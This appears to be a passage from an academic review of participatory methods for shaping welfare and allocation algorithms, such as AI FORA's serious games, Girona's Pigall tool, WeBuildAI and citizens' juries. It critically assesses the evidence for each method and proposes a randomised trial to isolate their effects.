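In *On Evaluating Social Learning Outcomes of Serious Games to Collaboratively Address Sustainability Problems*, Den Haan and Van der Voort (2018) warn that researchers often claim "social learning" without defining it. They distinguish between learning about a problem, changing one's views about what should happen, and building better relationships. In a welfare game, a social worker might learn how the scoring works, decide that debts should count for more, or come to trust what claimants tell her. A short test could measure what she knows about the scoring, but not whether she trusts claimants more.

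In *Targeting Social Learning and Engagement*, Bakhanova, Garcia and colleagues (2020) examine what games can add to participatory modelling. Like den Haan and Van der Voort, they draw largely on work about the environment, so their conclusions may not hold in a welfare office, where one player could later decide another's case.

ADD-ComMod, a French research project of the late 2000s, evaluated companion modelling by interviewing the people who designed the processes and those who took part. Such interviews can reveal effects that nobody had thought to measure. They are less reliable for judging the size of an effect, because designers want their work to have succeeded, participants may give polite answers, and neither group can know what an ordinary meeting would have achieved.

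Only a control group could show what the method itself achieves, and none of the published accounts of the games in Senegal, Mae Salaep, Lingmuteychu, Catalonia and Estonia describes one. The work in the Thai and Bhutanese villages continued over several years and included some follow-up, but AI FORA describes no later test of its players. Studies are also hard to compare. Szczepanska (2023), in *Foundations of GAM Research*, finds that research combining games and agent-based models has no standard methodology, and proposes a common scheme for documenting it.

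Männiste and colleagues conclude that a serious game can improve people's digital literacy. The Estonian students may well have learned something, but they were already taking a course on AI and social justice, and nobody tested them before and after the game. A simple test would have been to show each student the details of several clients and ask which colour the algorithm would assign to each client.

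In Spain, the organisers explained technical ideas in three ways. They described algorithmic bias as a statistical distortion in the data and as a possible cause of unequal services, and they compared it to a library that stocks books about only some neighbourhoods. Sabater, López and Campdepadrós report that participants went from listening to helping with the design as their technical understanding grew. This may also be because people tend to speak up more once they feel comfortable in a group.

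### Do players reach agreement?

The Estonian game required everyone to agree before the algorithm could change, so the students' unanimity can't count as an effect of the game.

Sabater and his co-authors report no major conflicts at the Spanish meetings, although migrants' organisations, social workers, officials and software developers all took part. They describe one useful kind of disagreement, in which developers and academics proposed ways of scoring applicants and social workers pointed out what these missed. The group arrived at clear rules that staff could override in exceptional cases. This is a real compromise, though someone still has to decide which cases are exceptional. The lack of conflict may mean that people agreed, or that some kept their objections to themselves.

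Private scores would help to answer this. Suppose five social workers separately give an applicant totals of 17, 19, 20, 23 and 26 before a game, and 20, 21, 21, 21 and 22 afterwards. The average is 21 both times, but the range has shrunk from nine points to two. The organisers should then ask the social workers to score applicants they have never discussed. If those scores are also close, the social workers probably now interpret the scale in a common way and are not just remembering what the group said about one person.

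### Are the rules better?

AI FORA's best evidence shows flaws in the existing rules. Social workers in Catalonia scored identical profiles differently and used criteria missing from the official matrix. Two workers scoring the same profile differently is enough to show that the matrix allows inconsistent scoring, so this finding doesn't need a control group.

There is much less evidence that the new rules were an improvement. In the Spanish comparison, most applicants received different starting scores under the two rulesets, and the Estonian team tracked no quantitative results. Ahrweiler acknowledges that the case studies generally covered immediate perceptions or thresholds in the system. They did not cover long-term effects on fairness, trust or people's lives, and she considers them of limited value for prescribing policy.

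She also writes that the policy workshops confirmed the project's main hypothesis, that involving stakeholders makes AI-supported decisions more transparent and ethically sound. Her evidence is that policymakers consistently thought the participatory approach added legitimacy. Their approval is a good reason to continue the work, but testing the hypothesis would require comparing decisions made with and without stakeholders.

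Even a comparison with real outcomes needs care. Suppose the Estonian team had applied both algorithms to the records of 1,000 former job seekers, 300 of whom were still unemployed a year later.

| | Initial algorithm | Changed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Job seekers rated red (most support) | 250 | 600 |
| Of the 300 still unemployed, number rated red | 120 | 180 |

The changed algorithm identifies 60 more of the people who needed help than the initial one. But it rates 60 per cent of all job seekers red and the same share of those who stayed unemployed, so it does no better than choosing 600 people at random. The initial algorithm rated 25 per cent of all job seekers red but 40 per cent of those who stayed unemployed, so it was better at distinguishing them from the others. The changes on the Estonian menu could easily weaken an algorithm in this way, since three of the four could only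 lower a client's score.

### Have agencies changed what they do?

AI FORA presented its work to policymakers and other experts at workshops, including these:

| Country | Date | Participants | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | May 2022 and May 2023 | Migrants' and workers' organisations, social workers, officials, developers and academics | Games, discussions and simulation |
| Germany | July 2024 | Ten people, including policymakers, refugee councils and academics | Mapping the asylum system and judging its fairness, efficiency and data quality |
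| Estonia | December 2024 | Eight experts from public and research institutions | Discussing data, staff skills and ethics |

Spanish policymakers recognised the inconsistent assessments from their own experience, but Ahrweiler says they took up the results gradually, which she attributes to institutional inertia, limited resources and a lack of technical expertise. She regards the main achievement as readiness for change more than change itself. She may be right, but readiness is difficult to verify unless someone returns later to see what the agencies did. The Spanish workshops can't provide that check because people played the games at those same meetings.

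The Estonian experts thought full automation suitable for routine decisions such as traffic fines and birth grants, but wanted people to remain involved in complex cases. They saw poor and inaccessible data as the main obstacle. The published list of institutions doesn't include the Unemployment Insurance Fund, whose assessment system had inspired the game, but the researchers had already shared their results with the fund's management. Ahrweiler writes that this enabled the fund to improve how it implements its system, but she doesn't name a change. Trumm, Männiste and Vihalemm think it reasonable to expect that the workshop will influence policy, though this is still a prediction.

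The German participants suggested an AI tool that would guide refugees through the procedure and put them in touch with organisations that could help. They disagreed about how far technology could reduce unfair treatment, and warned against using it merely to "optimize an unfair system". The agent-based model was still under development, so the participants worked with a simplified map of the asylum system.

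Some findings were stated more strongly as they were passed on to policymakers. In the Estonian game, 15 students disclosed details of imaginary people, and nobody measured how willing they were to do so. Trumm and his co-authors write that the game illustrated that people are more willing to share data when they benefit from it. In the closing chapter, Ahrweiler writes that the game demonstrated this about "citizens".

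Ahrweiler also tells policymakers the German model showed that overstretched administrations make more errors. The simulation could not have tested this, because the programmers had made appeals against overstretched offices more likely to succeed. A policymaker who sees only the conclusion can't tell that it began as an assumption, so each finding should be labelled as observed, simulated or assumed.

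Involving an agency early seems to help, but it isn't enough. Wurster, Luque Capellas and colleagues describe a well-designed transport model in Colombia that made little progress because data were scarce and local authorities were barely engaged. AI FORA engaged officials, yet no agency appears to have adopted a rule from its games. The clearest case of a changed rule is still Lingmuteychu, where the players themselves controlled the release of water.

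### Pigall in Girona

The project closest to practical use is Pigall, an AI tool that Girona's city council developed for its social services. Sabater and colleagues call it an extension of their AI FORA case study, so it could look like proof that an agency has adopted the method.

Girona has about 109,000 inhabitants, and its basic social services deal with an average of 130 people or households a day. The city council's presentation *Intel·ligència Artificial aplicada als Serveis Socials de Girona* describes Pigall, a tool that uses machine learning to identify older people who may be vulnerable and households at risk of losing their homes. Pigall also groups benefit applicants by profile, detects changes in demand and forecasts when in the year a budget will run out. It supports planning and professional decisions but makes no automatic decisions about people.

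The council developed Pigall in five steps. Social services staff identified a need, and the team then explored the data, built predictive models, created a web interface, and tested the tool and trained its users. The presentation emphasises constant dialogue between social and technical staff, but it doesn't mention a game, an agent-based model or a ruleset agreed by stakeholders. It also describes no role for claimants in that dialogue.

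Pigall therefore learns from data, not from rules agreed in a game. Girona does restrict what the tool may use, excluding nationality, gender and country of birth unless they are directly relevant, for example in a study of gender-based violence. These limits are a policy choice that players could debate in a game, but the presentation doesn't attribute them to one.

Sabater and colleagues say that Pigall confirmed how important social workers' insights are for avoiding ethical problems. This is plausible, but the claim would be much stronger with an example of a feature that the council changed or abandoned because a social worker objected. According to apd.cat's *Girona takes Pigall to the MWC* (2026), the council presented the tool at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026. The University of Girona helped develop it, and the EU's Next Generation pandemic recovery funds paid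 for it.

Pigall could still be useful in a future game. If players proposed more generous housing support, its budget forecast might show them that the money would run out in September.

### WeBuildAI: letting individual models vote

People can also shape an algorithm without playing a game. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. For each donation, someone has to choose which organisation receives the food. The nearest one is convenient for the volunteer, but one further away may serve poorer people.

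Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's staff helped to design an algorithm for choosing which organisation should get a donation. They first discussed which factors should count, such as travel time, poverty, the size of the organisation and how recently it had received food. Each participant then looked at many pairs of possible recipients and chose one from each pair. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, compare them with the model learned from their choices and decide which represented them better.

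For a new donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the rankings are votes. The researchers combined them with the Borda count, which gives more points for higher places. Suppose three models rank four organisations, with three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last:

| Organisation | Staff member's model | Recipient's model | Volunteer's model | Total |
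|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | **6** |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

B wins although it is nobody's first choice. The result can change if some votes count for more. If the staff member's model had more than 60 per cent of the total weight and the other two shared the rest equally, A would win. The stakeholders in Pittsburgh also decided how much influence each group should have, and gave the non-profit's staff the most.

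Lee and colleagues applied the resulting algorithm to past donations and concluded that it distributed food more fairly than the staff had, without sacrificing efficiency. Because the algorithm and the staff handled the same donations, this is better evidence of improvement than AI FORA's comparison of its two Spanish rulesets. But it doesn't show what would happen in daily use, when a volunteer might refuse a trip or an organisation might turn food away. Participants also felt that their models represented them and that the process was fair, though a group that had designed rules through discussion alone might have felt the same.

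This approach keeps people's views separate, so a claimant can make her comparisons without a department head listening, and the organisers can see whether claimants and staff want different things. In a game, a persuasive player can influence everyone else.

However, a simulation can show people how a queue will develop over several months, which they can't see by comparing two recipients at a time. Players in a game can also object to both options or mention a factor that nobody put on the list.

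### Citizens' juries

A citizens' jury brings together a small cross-section of the public to hear expert witnesses, discuss a question and make recommendations. *Trading off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two such juries in the UK, each with 18 people and lasting five days. The jurors compared more accurate AI systems with less accurate ones that were easier to explain, then voted on which they preferred for diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, selecting job applicants and dealing with offenders.

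The jurors favoured accuracy in the two medical cases but considered explanations at least as important in the other two. A general question about whether AI should be explainable would not have revealed this difference. An agency choosing between a coded rule and a neural network could learn a lot by asking a jury about its own service.

Juries have time to question witnesses about law, costs and alternatives, and the organisers can ask jurors whether an agency should use a system at all. But a recommendation such as "applicants should receive an explanation" is much less precise than a rule. Jurors may also have no experience of the service, so they can't replace the claimants and social workers who know how it works.

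| | Game with a simulation | WeBuildAI | Citizens' jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants do | Assess cases and change rules | Compare pairs of cases | Question witnesses and deliberate |
| Result | A shared ruleset | Individual models and a way to combine them | Recommendations with reasons |
| Participants' time | Four hours in Estonia | A series of sessions | Five days in the UK |
| Main preparation | Building the model and the game | Choosing factors and building the software | Recruiting jurors and briefing witnesses |
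| Main weakness | Results depend on the model's assumptions | People don't see long-term effects | Someone else must write the exact rules |

One of the British juries took up 90 person-days. The Estonian game took 18 students four hours each, or nine person-days in total. That is a tenth of the jury's time, but it excludes the modellers' time. The Spanish team spent about seven months on its model before the workshop. An agency with one simple question might do better to hold a jury. A game becomes more worthwhile if the agency can reuse the model whenever it revises its rules.

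### A trial that could isolate the method's effect

A randomised trial could show whether the game and the model add anything to an ordinary discussion. Suppose researchers recruit 600 claimants, social workers and other residents and form 75 groups of eight, all with the same mix of people. They assign 25 groups at random to each of three conditions:

- **Discussion.** The group reads about the existing procedure and some applicants, then discusses the rules.
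- **Game.** The group assesses the same applicants in a game before changing the rules.
- **Game with a model.** The group also sees a simulation of its proposed changes and can revise them.

Every group would have one day, the same budget to distribute and the same form for writing down its rules. Otherwise, the groups with a model might do better only because they had more time. Programmers who don't know which condition a group was in would code its rules and list every gap they had to fill.

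The researchers should treat each group as one result, because its eight members influence one another. With 25 groups per condition, they would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two conditions, which is a large effect. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many groups. Even the smaller trial would take 600 person-days, nearly as many as seven of the British juries.

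To measure consistency, a program could count the combinations of attributes for which each ruleset gives no result or contradictory ones.

For the held-out cases, the players would privately rank 20 applicants they had not seen, and the researchers would compare these rankings with the coded ruleset's. The researchers should also simulate each ruleset's effects on a new population, using a model with somewhat different assumptions from the one in the game. If they used the same model, groups that had already seen it would have an advantage from practice.

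Claimants, social workers and taxpayers who didn't play the game could then read pairs of rulesets, with examples of their effects, and say which they would accept. Only some of them should be told how each ruleset was made. If a ruleset is more popular only among those who know it came from a game, they are responding to the process and not to the rules.

Comparing the game with the discussion would show the effect of playing, and comparing the two game conditions would show what the model adds. A fourth condition, in which groups discuss the rules and use the model without playing, would need another 200 people. It would be worth including if the researchers could afford it, because the model may produce most of the effect, in which case an agency could skip the game.

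The trial couldn't show whether agencies would adopt better rules. To find out, researchers could ask an agency to promise, before the first session, to publish which proposals it adopts and why it rejects the others. They could then check a year later whether its staff are following the new rules.
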